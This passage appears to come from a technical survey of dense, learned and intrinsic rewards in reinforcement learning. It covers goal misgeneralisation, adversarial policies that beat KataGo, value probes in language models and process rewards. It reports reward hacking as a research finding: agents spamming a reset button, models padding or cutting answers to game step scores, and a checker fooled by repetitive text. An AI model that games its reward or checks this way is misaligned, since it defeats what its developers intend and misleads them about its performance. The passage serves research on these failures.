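Zheng and colleagues tested a learned intrinsic reward on 15 Atari games. Learners trained with it outscored the same learner without an intrinsic reward in all 15, and by more than ten per cent in nine. The comparison favours their method, because they picked the best of several settings for it in each game and left the plain learner at its defaults. They also trained five simulated robots that received their accumulated reward only every 20 steps. The learned reward improved the performance of four and worsened that of the fifth, a four-legged robot called Ant.

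They then trained the robots' policies on the intrinsic reward alone. Three robots did about as well as they had with both rewards, one did worse and one did better. So the dense intrinsic reward could largely replace the environmental one, but only while the environmental reward was still used to correct it after every update.

#### What the learned rewards captured

Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, extended the method over many lives. Each life starts with a random policy and lasts for many episodes. The policy trains only on the intrinsic reward, while the outer update adjusts that reward to raise the environmental return over the whole life. Tracing the reward's effect through thousands of policy updates would take too much computation, so the method traces it through a limited number and uses a learned value function to estimate the rest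 of the life's return. The intrinsic reward network takes in the life's history so far, including past environmental rewards.

In one set of rooms, a hidden goal stayed in the same place throughout an agent's life of 200 episodes. The learned reward encouraged the agent to visit new places until it found the goal, and then to go straight back there. Hand-written bonuses for novelty and curiosity kept rewarding exploration after the goal was found. In another task, object B was always bad, while the values of A and C varied between lives. The learned reward led the agent to try A and C in separate episodes and then settle on the better one. In a third task, the agent had to collect a key, which had no value in itself, before it could open any box. Agents trained on the environmental reward never learned to open a box, while those trained on the learned reward played almost optimally.

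In the most telling case, the rewards for objects A and C swapped every 250 episodes. A few episodes before each swap, the learned reward turned negative for the object that was still best. This weakened the agent's habit of choosing that object, so it adapted quickly after the swap. The dense reward opposed the environmental reward for those few episodes, and this increased the agent's return over its whole life. If the swaps stopped, the same penalty would probably drive the agent away from the best object with no later benefit.

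The comparison with ordinary agents is uneven because those agents began each life with no knowledge from earlier lives. RL², a method that carries over a whole learned policy, did better than the learned reward on the original task. But when Zheng and colleagues reversed the meaning of the movement actions, RL² did poorly, while the learned reward still taught new agents well. The learned reward scored changes in the agent's situation rather than its actions, so it also worked for agents with extra diagonal moves and agents that used Q-learning.

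Wang, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Automatic Reward Design via Learning Motivation-Consistent Intrinsic Rewards*, tried a simpler way to keep the intrinsic reward consistent with the environmental one. Their intrinsic reward is a weighted sum of events that a programmer lists, such as eating an apple or eating poison. They calculate the direction in which each reward would change the policy, then adjust the weights to reduce the angle between the two directions. As with other learned signals, the two rewards may still disagree in situations the agent hasn't visited.

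### What happens when the rewards stop

In all of this work, the environmental reward remains available to correct the dense one. *Value Internalization* (Rong and Kleiman-Weiner, 2024) studies what happens when the environmental reward disappears. It models how children keep the values that adults taught them, using an agent in a 5-by-5 grid with a simulated caregiver.

The caregiver gave the agent a reward of 0.4 whenever it reached a green square. Each move forward carried a penalty of 0.045, and turning on the spot carried none. The caregiver left after 6,000 episodes, and an ordinary PPO agent then quickly stopped going to the square.

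With the caregiver present, walking four cells to the square incurs a penalty of 0.18 and earns a reward of 0.4. Without the caregiver, the walk brings only the penalty, so the best policy is to stay put. The agent stopped pursuing the designer's goal because it was closely following its current reward.

A second kind of agent used the caregiver's visits to train a reward model, a network that predicts the caregiver's reward for a given state and action. After the caregiver left, the agent trained on these predictions and still reached the square as often as an agent whose caregiver stayed. Agents that had first trained with one obstacle in the grid kept learning from the reward model in grids with five. They did significantly better than agents that had stopped learning, and their results were not significantly different from those of agents still trained on the caregiver's actual rewards.

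Rong and Kleiman-Weiner then trained the reward model on a twelfth of the data. After the caregiver left, the agents drifted from the original reward. During the same training run, their dense internal reward rose while the number of squares they reached fell. Some walked in loops that the model rated highly and never arrived at the square.

Very small errors might be enough to cause it. Turning has no penalty, so any positive prediction for a turn makes spinning on the spot slightly rewarding, and an error above 0.045 on forward moves makes pointless walking rewarding too. As with approximate advantages, such errors add up around a loop. Because the caregiver has left, no further reward corrects them. Only better training beforehand or the caregiver's return would help.

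The agents learned to help others in the same way. In another experiment, a boulder blocked a second player's path, and the caregiver rewarded the agents when that player reached its goal. After the caregiver left, agents with a reward model kept moving boulders out of the way, while agents without one stopped. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner point out that a caregiver might more naturally praise the agent for moving the boulder, which would teach the agent that moving boulders is the goal.

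### A searched reward and an unforeseen button

Metoyer's hand-designed reward for relieving needs had failed once agents could reset those needs at will. In *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, Metoyer (2026) let a search design the needs instead, to test whether it could find a reward that resists tampering.

Each candidate reward has four needs, which the agent relieves by seeing a new view, picking something up, dropping it, and opening or closing a door or box. Each need has a weight, an amount of relief and a refill rate, so twelve numbers define a candidate. One search used CMA-ES, an evolutionary method that samples candidates around a centre and moves the centre towards the better ones. The other drew candidates at random. Each search tried 120 rewards on two MiniGrid tasks, with three training runs per task, and retested its best three on new runs. Metoyer published the search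 plan and the statistical tests before starting.

The score is the average success rate over the whole of training, so an agent scores well if it learns early and stays reliable. These are the means over 20 final runs:

| Reward | DoorKey (used in search) | UnlockPickup (used in search) | KeyCorridor (held out) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by CMA-ES | 0.837 | 0.349 | 0.457 |
| Chosen by random search | 0.867 | 0.294 | 0.298 |
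| Task reward only | 0.286 | 0.003 | 0.004 |
| Task reward and novelty bonus | 0.603 | 0.006 | 0.064 |
| Hand-designed needs | 0.903 | 0.073 | 0.768 |

On the held-out task, KeyCorridor, the CMA-ES reward beat all three alternatives that Metoyer had registered for comparison: the random-search reward, the novelty bonus and the task reward alone. Agents with the hand-designed needs, which were not part of the registered comparisons, solved the task in 20 of 20 runs, compared with 4 of 20 for the CMA-ES reward. But Metoyer had built those needs around the events that matter in KeyCorridor, picking up the key and opening the locked door. On UnlockPickup, where the needs had to use general events, they did much worse than the searched reward.

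The CMA-ES reward gives a bonus for only the first door of each episode. KeyCorridor has several doors, so Metoyer suggests that the agent may use up this bonus on an ordinary door before it reaches the locked one, but nobody has tested this. If so, it would be a small example of a reward that suits the tasks used in the search better than it suits a new one.

Metoyer then gave new agents a free reset button, which no candidate had faced during the search. On DoorKey, agents with the CMA-ES reward solved the task in all 20 runs without the button, with a mean score of 0.829, but in only 4 of 20 runs with it, with a mean score of 0.136. Agents with only the task reward had done better than that in separate runs, scoring 0.286.

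Metoyer had predicted the collapse from the weights. All four weights are positive, so a single press at the start earns the agent the maximum reward from needs, here 0.64. As with the hand-designed reward, the agents collected almost all of it (0.637 on average) while their choices remained close to random. Near the end of training they pressed on only 7.9 per cent of steps.

A search that included the button might have found a safer reward, such as one that penalizes resets. Metoyer didn't try this, and such a search would protect only against exploits the designer had thought of. The test also covers only one reward and one task.

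### Rare births and constant appetites

Natural selection resembles these searches. It selects for reproduction, which happens far too rarely and too late to teach an animal what to do in the next minute. Animals instead inherit hunger, thirst, pain and curiosity, which give them feedback on their behaviour all day. Singh and colleagues called their outer score "fitness" because of this parallel, and they argue that play and exploration are rewarding in themselves because they helped ancestors to reproduce.

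David Ackley and Michael Littman simulated such a process in *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution* (1991). *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) summarises the method. Every creature inherits two neural networks, one that chooses actions and one that evaluates situations. During the creature's life, learning changes the action network using the other network's evaluations. Creatures whose inherited evaluations lead them to learn useful behaviour have more offspring, so selection shapes the evaluations without anyone setting them by hand.

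Ackley and Littman found that learning and evolution together produced surviving populations more often than either alone. When they ran one well-adapted population far beyond the normal time limit, it eventually died out.

This kind of design can let inherited goals decay. Suppose creatures at first learn to eat plants because their evaluation network rates eating highly. Over many generations, mutations make newborns eat plants without learning. A mutation that damages the evaluation network's rating of food now does little harm, because the creatures already eat. Selection therefore no longer removes such mutations, and the damage can build up until learning leads older creatures away from food. The extinction is consistent with this explanation, though a population can die out for many other reasons.

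In the simulated world of *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action by Simulating Birth and Death* (2024), each agent inherits a reward function from its parent and learns from it while hunting for food. Whether an agent dies or has offspring depends on its age and energy, not on a central score, and the population size can change. Selection should then favour any reward function that makes the population grow.

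#### Animals that stopped earning their food

Keller and Marian Breland trained animals for shows and advertising, with food as the reward. In *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (1961), they describe how well-trained animals gradually got worse at the tasks they had learned. A raccoon learned to pick up a coin and drop it into a container, though it had trouble letting go. When it had to deposit two coins for each reward, it sometimes spent minutes rubbing them together and dipping them into the container. The rubbing grew worse over time, although it earned nothing and delayed the food.

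The Brelands trained pigs to carry large wooden coins to a piggy bank. The pigs did this eagerly at first, but over some weeks they began to drop the coins on the way, push them along with their snouts and toss them in the air. One pig eventually took about ten minutes to move four coins about six feet and didn't get enough to eat in a day. Making the pigs hungrier didn't stop the behaviour, which appeared in one pig after another. The Brelands named it instinctive drift, because the learned behaviour slid towards what the species does with food in the wild, such as rooting in pigs or rubbing and dipping prey in raccoons.

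This looks like drift from a sparse reward to a dense inherited one, because the trainer's food came only after the whole task, while rooting may be satisfying from moment to moment. But an animal may also root because an object linked with food triggers the movement, with no reward involved. We can't tell from the Brelands' reports which explanation is right. They do show that behaviour can move away from what earns a reward even while training with that reward continues, and that a stronger need for the reward doesn't always prevent this.

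### Is evolution a fair model of training?

Writers on alignment often treat evolution as a precedent. Natural selection favoured reproduction, but it produced people who want food, company and sex, and many of them use contraception. These writers argue that if training selects networks for reward, the networks may likewise end up pursuing something other than reward.

Byrnes rejected this comparison in *Against Evolution as an Analogy for How Humans Will Create AGI* (2021), where AGI means artificial general intelligence. He distinguishes evolution, which slowly designed the brain's learning algorithm and innate rewards, from the learning each brain does within a lifetime. He expects programmers to write the learning algorithm and the reward themselves, as they do today. Training a network would then correspond to one lifetime of learning, and the programmers would take the place of evolution.

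In *Evolution Provides No Evidence for the Sharp Left Turn* (2023), Quintin Pope, another alignment researcher, disputes that evolution is evidence for a "sharp left turn", a hypothetical jump in an AI system's abilities after which it is no longer aligned. He argues that each person today learns afresh, in modern surroundings, from inherited rewards, rather than training in the ancestral environment and then moving to the modern one. A hunter-gatherer and an office worker are therefore the results of two training runs, and the difference between them is weak evidence of how one trained network behaves in a new situation. Evolution also couldn't copy what a person had learned into the next generation's genes, whereas training adjusts a network's weights directly.

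These objections weaken any direct inference from contraception to neural networks. They leave room for two replies.

Some designers put a search around the learner. Metoyer's experiment and the many-lives version of the gradient method both have an outer process that scores results and an inner one that learns from a dense reward. Evolution is a close model for these designs, and it would lead us to expect failures like the collapse after the reset action became available. The comparison is weaker for a programmer who writes a reward and trains a single network on it.

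The second reply is that the same question arises even if we accept Byrnes's lifetime comparison. A person's learned desires can differ from the innate rewards that shaped them, as Byrnes himself argues about people who refuse an addictive drug. His objection therefore changes which gap we should study, but he doesn't claim that this gap is harmless. Pope's point is also limited, because a network whose weights stay fixed after training really does train in one environment and move to another, which makes it more exposed to the change than a person who keeps learning. Further learning helps only if the signal is still right, and the agents with a poor model of their caregiver got worse by learning from that model.

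## What game-playing agents pursue when the reward moves

An experimenter can find out what a trained network pursues by fixing its weights and moving the reward to a place it never occupied in training. Langosco, Koch and colleagues did this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) with agents trained on sparse environmental rewards. These agents had no other reward, apart from a small bonus that PPO commonly adds to keep choices varied, so any dense signal they followed was one they had formed themselves.

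### A coin at the end of every level

CoinRun is a simple video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin gives the only reward, which is 10, and ends the episode. Langosco and colleagues trained agents with PPO on 100,000 generated levels for 200 million steps. The coin was always at the far right, next to a wall.

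Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random places. The agents still avoided the enemies and obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Going right and going to the coin had earned the same return in training, and the agents had learned to go right. The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

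The share of coins collected is a poor measure of what an agent pursues, because an agent that runs right will hit many coins by accident. In a repeat of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.50 per cent. Better avoidance of monsters and lava could explain the difference. When the trained agent missed a coin, it kept going right.

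Small changes to the training levels greatly reduced the problem. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in 2 per cent of training levels (about 2,000), agents became much more likely to pursue it in the test. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, spread the coins over the rightmost fifth of each level, and their agent learned to find coins anywhere.

The same remedy worked less well in a maze. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a piece of cheese that was always in the upper right corner, and it still went to that corner after they moved the cheese. They then trained agents with the cheese placed randomly in a region around the corner. The agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large, even though the cheese was no longer always in the corner during training.

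The difference may arise because the two mistakes reduce the reward by different amounts. An agent that runs past a coin can lose the whole reward. An agent that goes to the corner first and then looks for nearby cheese takes only a few extra steps, and with the discount factor of 0.999 used here, five extra steps reduce the reward by 0.5 per cent. If so, varied training corrects a proxy only as strongly as the proxy's failures reduce the return.

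In another maze, the agent received a reward for reaching a yellow line during training. When it then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. The training reward did not favour colour over shape, so the preference must have come from the network and the way it learned.

Each agent in these experiments trained on the varied levels from the start, so the results show how to prevent a proxy from forming. They don't show whether training on those levels would correct an agent that had already learned to run right. The agents were also tested only after training, so the results don't show whether they pursued a different goal earlier.

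### Keys without chests

In the keys-and-chests task, the agent moves through a maze, picks up keys and uses each key to open one chest. Only opening a chest gives a reward. This task is closer to the central question because the proxy, picking up keys, occurs earlier and more often than the reward.

The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key led to a reward. Langosco and colleagues then reversed the proportions. With six keys and three chests, for example, the last three keys are useless, and collecting them only delays the reward. The agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the keys in its own inventory, which the game displays in the top right corner of the screen.

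Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent learned to collect keys partly because keys are less sparse than opened chests. A plausible mechanism involves the critic. Although keys earned no reward themselves, each new key raised the future return in training, so an accurate critic would produce a positive temporal-difference error when the agent picked one up. PPO would then strengthen the actions that led to the key.

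That signal would have been correct in training. The habit it left behind became a mistake only when keys were no longer scarce.

### The critic and the policy learn different proxies

An experimenter can also check whether PPO's critic assigns high value to the states the policy seeks. Langosco and colleagues gave the CoinRun critic 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a visible coin. Its value estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage.

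They then made the end wall permeable. The critic's estimate was highest when the agent was just to the left of the wall, where the coin usually lies in training, so an agent that followed its critic would have stopped there or come back. The agent ran through the wall and kept going right all 114 times it reached the wall.

The critic had learned something like "reach the wall", while the policy had learned "go right". The two shared most of one neural network and trained on the same rewards. But no training episode continued past the end wall, so neither had learned from anything beyond it.

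This result counts against a simple version of the argument that agents follow their own dense evaluations. The agent's dense evaluation matched its behaviour as far as the wall, but the policy didn't follow it any further. Turner's account, in which reward builds habits, fits this agent better than Byrnes's, in which a planner uses a value function. The result also means that a developer can't rely on the critic to predict what a PPO policy will do. Langosco and colleagues note that even if a critic had learned the true values, the policy might still pursue something else.

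### How a maximum inflates the estimates

The CoinRun critic's preference for the wall did no harm until the levels changed. In Q-learning, estimates can part from the true return even in familiar situations, because each update uses the highest estimate among the next actions:

target = r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

Suppose two actions are both worth 10, and each estimate is equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low. Each estimate is right on average, but the higher of the two is 11 in three cases out of four and 9 in the fourth. Its average is 10.5, which is too high because taking the maximum tends to select positive errors.

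With γ = 0.9, the update passes this excess back to the previous state as 0.45. If two actions there have new errors of the same size, the excess grows to 0.95, and the next update passes back 0.855. As the chain of such states gets longer, the amount passed back approaches 4.5, although no estimate started with an error larger than 1.

The bias grows with the number of actions. van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, show that if m actions are equally good and the errors are spread evenly between −1 and 1, the maximum is too high by

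(m − 1)/(m + 1)

on average. That is 0.33 for two actions and 0.82 for ten.

In tests on six Atari games, DQN, a neural-network form of Q-learning, ended up consistently overestimating the returns its policies actually earned, in some games vastly. In the two most extreme cases, the game score dropped when the overestimation began. Overestimation does harm when it is uneven, because it makes some actions look better than others that are really as good or better. An equal error on every action would not change the agent's choices.

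#### Two critics and the lower estimate

The same bias appears in actor-critic methods that train the actor to choose whatever the critic rates highly. Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, tested one such method on two simulated walking robots. They compared the critic's average estimate over 10,000 states with the average return from 1,000 episodes and found that the critic clearly overestimated. The error can compound because when the critic overrates a poor action, the actor learns to choose it, and the next updates build on the inflated estimate.

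Their remedy, now standard, is to train two critics and use the lower of the two estimates in each update. In the example with two actions worth 10, suppose the actor takes the action that the first critic rates higher. The first critic's estimate for that action is 11 with probability 3/4. The second critic's errors are independent, so its estimate for the same action is 11 with probability 1/2. The lower estimate is 11 only when both are 11, which has probability 3/8, and is otherwise 9. Its average is 9.75, an underestimate of 0.25, whereas the first critic alone would overestimate by 0.5.

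Fujimoto and colleagues prefer underestimates to overestimates because the actor avoids actions with low estimates, so the error spreads less. In their tests, the method greatly reduced overestimation. But in practice the critics are not fully independent, because they learn from the same stored experience and from each other's estimates.

Double DQN, which van Hasselt and colleagues proposed to correct overestimation, uses an older copy of the same network as its second estimator. Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025), in *Deep Double Q-learning*, report that overestimation persists because the copy is too similar to the original. They instead trained two value functions on separate samples of experience, which reduced overestimation further and outperformed Double DQN in 47 of 57 Atari games.

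This bias can't explain the CoinRun agent. A PPO critic learns the average return of the current policy and takes no maximum over actions.

### A Go program that was sure of winning

KataGo, an open-source program that plays Go far better than any human, uses its evaluation of positions to choose moves. Its network has a value head, which estimates the probability of winning from a given position, and a policy head, which suggests moves. A tree search combines the two to look ahead, and the number of visits measures how much it searches for each move.

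KataGo learned by playing against itself. Its value head learned to predict who would win, so it turns one result per game into an estimate of the winner from every position. The network also learned to predict other things, such as who would own each point on the board, but KataGo doesn't use those predictions to choose its moves.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained adversaries to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The first adversary won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo without search, after training with 0.13 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo. It tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing early, and this adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

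A second adversary, trained against the program with the new rule, lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. It won all 1,048 games when KataGo played without search, and 95.7 per cent of 1,052 games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which it plays far above human strength. Yet human amateurs can beat this adversary, because it wins only by exploiting a blind spot in KataGo's play.

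For most of a typical lost game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99 per cent. The estimate often fell sharply only one move before the adversary captured the ring.

More search helped KataGo a little. Against KataGo without the passing rule, the adversary won 97.3 per cent of games at 4,096 visits and still won 72 per cent of 50 games at 10 million visits, a search that can take more than an hour per move. A deeper search reaches positions closer to the capture, which KataGo judges more accurately, but it still relies on faulty estimates of the positions before them.

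#### How far retraining repaired the fault

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting 0.08 per cent of the program's training games from positions with the ring attack under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against the retrained network at 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it used a slightly different ring to win 47 per cent of 400 games at 4,096 visits.

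Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, followed up with newer versions of KataGo and two other defences. One was nine rounds of training in which an adversary looked for attacks and KataGo learned to resist them. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a transformer, a different type of network. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, adds a result at a higher search setting. Each attack in the table is one that the researchers trained or retrained against that defence:

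| Defence | Visits per move | Games won by the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, to May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| The same, to December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same, to December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| The same, to May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence, last attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence, new attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Transformer network | 65,536 | 78% |

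All of these attacks use a ring, but the rings differ in size, shape and contents. Tseng and colleagues report that people find the variants about equally easy to defend against, whereas KataGo's training on one variant did not carry over smoothly to the next. They also found an unrelated attack in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason. This attack won 91 per cent of games against the December 2023 version of KataGo at 512 visits.

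After the nine rounds of retraining, KataGo usually beat every earlier adversary when it used at least 16 visits. The new attacker won 81 per cent of games when KataGo used 512 visits, but only 4 per cent at 4,096. So retraining brought KataGo's estimates closer to the true result for attacks it had already faced and made new attacks harder to find. But training the new attacker took less than 5 per cent of the computation used to train the program it beat.

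The transformer also lost games, which suggests that the convolutional network was not the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because a program that only plays copies of itself may never reach the positions that would expose its mistake. This is the same problem of unvisited situations, and it occurs here even though every game ends with an exact and correct reward.

### Looking for value signals inside a network

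A network may also form an evaluation that doesn't appear in any of its outputs. Researchers look for one with a probe, a small separate model trained to predict something from the network's internal activity. If the probe succeeds, the information is present in the network. To show that the network uses the information, they have to change that activity and see whether the behaviour changes in the expected way.

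*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) examines an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. Nobody gave the agent a model of the puzzle or a search procedure, but parts of its internal memory correspond to squares of the grid and represent sequences of future actions and some of their consequences. According to the paper, the agent plans by applying a learned search procedure to a learned model.

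Hubinger and colleagues argued on theoretical grounds that training might produce search inside a network, and the plan in the agent's memory is evidence that it can. But the plan doesn't show how the agent scores plans, or whether those scores would still match the reward in an unfamiliar puzzle.

#### "Value neurons" in language models

A language model outputs probabilities for the next piece of text, but no estimate of whether it will succeed. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, looked for such an estimate inside models working on mathematics problems and other tasks. The reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, so the value of a half-written answer is the probability that the model will finish it correctly.

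Xu and colleagues trained a probe with temporal-difference learning to predict this value from one layer of the model. They then removed the probe's least important inputs. Even with less than 1 per cent of the layer's neurons left, the probe predicted success about as well as before. They call the remaining neurons "value neurons".

They also found "dopamine neurons", named after brain cells that signal errors in reward prediction. To measure these errors in a language model, they stopped an answer after each paragraph and had the model complete it several times. If 30 per cent of completions succeed before a paragraph and 80 per cent succeed after it, the temporal-difference error without discounting is +0.5. A second probe could predict these errors from a similarly small set of neurons. In two plotted examples, a neuron's activity peaks when the model makes a key step and dips when it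 makes a logical mistake.

Xu and colleagues motivate the search with a formula from an idealised form of reinforcement learning, in which the best policy satisfies

log π(a | s) = [Q(s, a) − V(s)] / τ

Here π(a | s) is the probability of taking action a in state s, and τ sets how random the policy is. The bracket contains the action's advantage, so we can work out the actions' relative scores from the policy's probabilities. With τ = 1, an agent that turns right 80 per cent of the time and left 20 per cent gives turning right a score about 1.39 (log 4) higher than turning left.

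The formula is only weak evidence that an evaluation guides an agent's choices, because it can convert any probabilities above zero into scores. This includes the probabilities of an agent that turns right 80% of the time out of habit.

The main probe results could also be explained more simply by problem difficulty. Xu and colleagues tested the value probe just before the model began its answer, when the chance of success depends largely on how hard the problem is. A model could represent that difficulty without using it to choose between lines of reasoning.

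#### Does switching the neurons off show that they steer?

Xu and colleagues went beyond decoding by setting the activity of 1 per cent of the neurons in a layer to zero. They tested a model with 7 billion parameters on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, where it normally answers 75.2 per cent correctly. For comparison, they switched off random neurons and neurons that Wanda, an existing method for ranking a network's parts by importance, had selected:

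| Layer | Value neurons off | Random neurons off | Wanda's choice off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.0% | 77.0% | 74.8% |
| 3 | 13.6% | 73.4% | 48.2% |
| 4 | 29.4% | 73.8% | 67.0% |
| 5 | 1.2% | 74.4% | 73.4% |

Switching off the value neurons in layer 2 also reduced accuracy on another mathematics test from 93.0 to 52.8 per cent. Accuracy changed little on two tests of factual recall, from 42.6 to 46.2 per cent on one and from 27.2 to 24.2 per cent on the other. Xu and colleagues take this as a sign that the neurons may be specifically connected with reward.

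General damage could produce the same pattern, because a recall question may need one step while a mathematics problem needs many. If the damage has a 2 per cent chance of spoiling each step, a one-step answer survives 98 per cent of the time and a fifty-step answer only 36 per cent. Xu and colleagues warn that the evidence is not conclusive. The selected neurons may overlap with neurons that have unusually large activity, and a probe trained on different answers might select different neurons.

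The collapse in accuracy shows that the model needs something the value neurons carry, which may or may not be an evaluation. To test whether these neurons steer the model's reasoning, an experimenter could leave its ability to reason intact and change only the apparent value of what it has written. This would mean raising the neurons' activity during a failing line of argument and lowering it during a promising one. If the model uses these neurons to decide whether to continue, it should stick with the failing argument and abandon the promising one.

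### Wrong evaluation, habit or misperception

An agent that fails in a new situation may be evaluating wrongly, acting from habit without evaluating, or not recognising what is in front of it.

Langosco and colleagues propose a formal test for goal misgeneralisation. It classifies an agent as misgeneralising if its reward is low but a goal explains its path better than a simple reflex does. On paths they constructed in a grid, the test correctly separated paths towards an old goal from mostly random wandering. But the reflexes it considers respond only to the type of square directly ahead. A table with one stored move for every square could also take an agent to the old goal by the shortest route, without evaluating anything. The test can therefore detect directed behaviour, but it can't show that the agent evaluates where it is going.

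In CoinRun, the network never saw a coin in the middle of a level during training, so it may not register one there. That would also explain why the coin didn't affect the critic. Agents trained with coins in varied places had to learn both to recognise a coin anywhere and to go for it, so their success doesn't show which of the two the original agents lacked.

In a forum discussion of *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, an experienced player reports that current neural-network Go programs all badly misjudge the same final positions, although they may favor different moves. This suggests that the fault lies in how the programs evaluate positions, and makes a fixed habit of play a less likely explanation.

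The judgement could still be wrong because the network represents the board incorrectly. Wang and colleagues compared two positions that differ by a single stone, which breaks the ring. The network's activity was fairly similar up to layer 25, but a few channels in layer 26 differed strongly, and retraining against the attack had changed those channels in a similar way. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the programs fail to represent ring shapes, which amateurs easily learn to recognise. KataGo's value head may therefore be producing a sensible estimate from an incorrect representation of the board in earlier layers. Its estimate also drops once the capture is imminent, which suggests the program was still playing to win and had misjudged its position.

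An experimenter could test this by correcting KataGo's value estimates for ring positions during the search while leaving its policy head unchanged. If KataGo then avoided the trap, the wrong estimates would be enough to explain its losses. Correcting the CoinRun critic in the same way would not change the agent's behavior, because the trained policy doesn't use the critic to choose actions.

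## Dense rewards in the training of language models

A language model working through a mathematics problem has the same difficulty as KataGo, because it makes hundreds of choices and gets one result. In reinforcement-learning terms, its state is the problem plus the text written so far, and its action is the next piece of text. The environmental reward, called an outcome reward, is typically 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. A process reward scores each intermediate step, such as a line of algebra or a move in a game. Process rewards have led to large gains for some teams, but for others they have reduced a model's success rate to zero.

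### Marking attempts against each other

Many language models train without a critic. A method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) has the model attempt each task several times and uses the group's average in place of a critic's estimate:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Here rᵢ is the reward for attempt i, and the standard deviation measures how widely the rewards spread around their mean. As in PPO, training makes attempts with a positive advantage Aᵢ more likely and the others less likely.

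Suppose one of four attempts is correct. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43. The correct attempt therefore has an advantage of 1.73, and each wrong attempt has one of −0.58. If all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that task.

This matters less if the model already succeeds sometimes. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a reasoning model with GRPO, using groups of 16 attempts per question and rewarding only correct answers and the required format. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. A model with a 15.6 per cent chance of success on every question would fail all 16 attempts on only about 7 per cent of questions, so it could learn from almost every group.

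### Why DeepSeek gave up process reward models

A process reward model (PRM) is a network trained to score each step of a model's reasoning. DeepSeek decided against using PRMs or any other neural reward model for reasoning tasks because it had seen them lead to reward hacking in large training runs, where the model being trained earns a high score by exploiting faults in the scoring. Retraining the reward model to fix these faults would have required more computation and complicated the process. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which traces how the project developed, lists two further reasons from DeepSeek's report: a single step is hard to define in general reasoning, and the correctness of an intermediate step is hard to judge.

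DeepSeek used learned reward models for helpfulness and safety, which no simple rule can check. It used the preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps in the final stage, because it had found that longer training on them may lead to reward hacking.

This is a report of engineering experience. It doesn't show whether the trouble came from wrong scores or from the way training used them.

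### When good step scores add up to a bad lesson

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, separated those two possibilities. They trained a PRM on solutions whose individual steps people had marked as right or wrong, then used its scores to train three Qwen models on mathematics. When they used the usual return, which adds a step's own score to all later ones, training collapsed almost at once.

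In one training example, the answer had three steps of preliminary thinking and six solution steps, some of them wrong. The PRM's negative scores for the wrong steps were reasonable, but the summed rewards were 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82 for the three thinking steps and negative for all six solution steps. Training on such answers makes preliminary thinking more likely and solution steps less likely, and the models learned to write preliminaries without ever solving the problem.

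Cheng and colleagues replaced the sum with a minimum. Each step up to the worst one gets the worst step's score, and steps after it get zero. If an answer has step scores of 0.9, 0.9 and −0.7, the sum is 1.1 and the minimum is −0.7. Adding three empty steps that score 0.9 each raises the sum to 3.8 but doesn't change the minimum, so padding no longer increases the reward. The minimum also suits proofs and calculations better, since one wrong step can invalidate the whole result.

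In practice they used a smooth version that multiplies each score by a weight:

weight of step i = exp(−rᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(−rⱼ/T)

A lower score gets a larger weight, and as the temperature T approaches zero, all the weight moves to the worst step. In the example above, every step now had a negative return, and the first wrong step had the lowest.

Models trained this way did about as well as models trained on checked final answers, with about 30 per cent as many training steps. Mixing in 10 per cent of verifiable rewards worked better. The best model averaged 53.3 per cent over five mathematics benchmarks.

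The minimum didn't remove every exploit. Cheng and colleagues also describe models that cut their answers to one step or none. The outcome reward was also flawed, because the answer checker sometimes accepted long, repetitive text as correct, and training could then collapse within five updates.

The comparison kept the PRM the same and changed the rule for combining its scores, so it shows that summing them caused the early collapse. But it covers only one PRM and one family of models, and DeepSeek's trouble may have had another cause.

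### Step scores from a program that can solve the task

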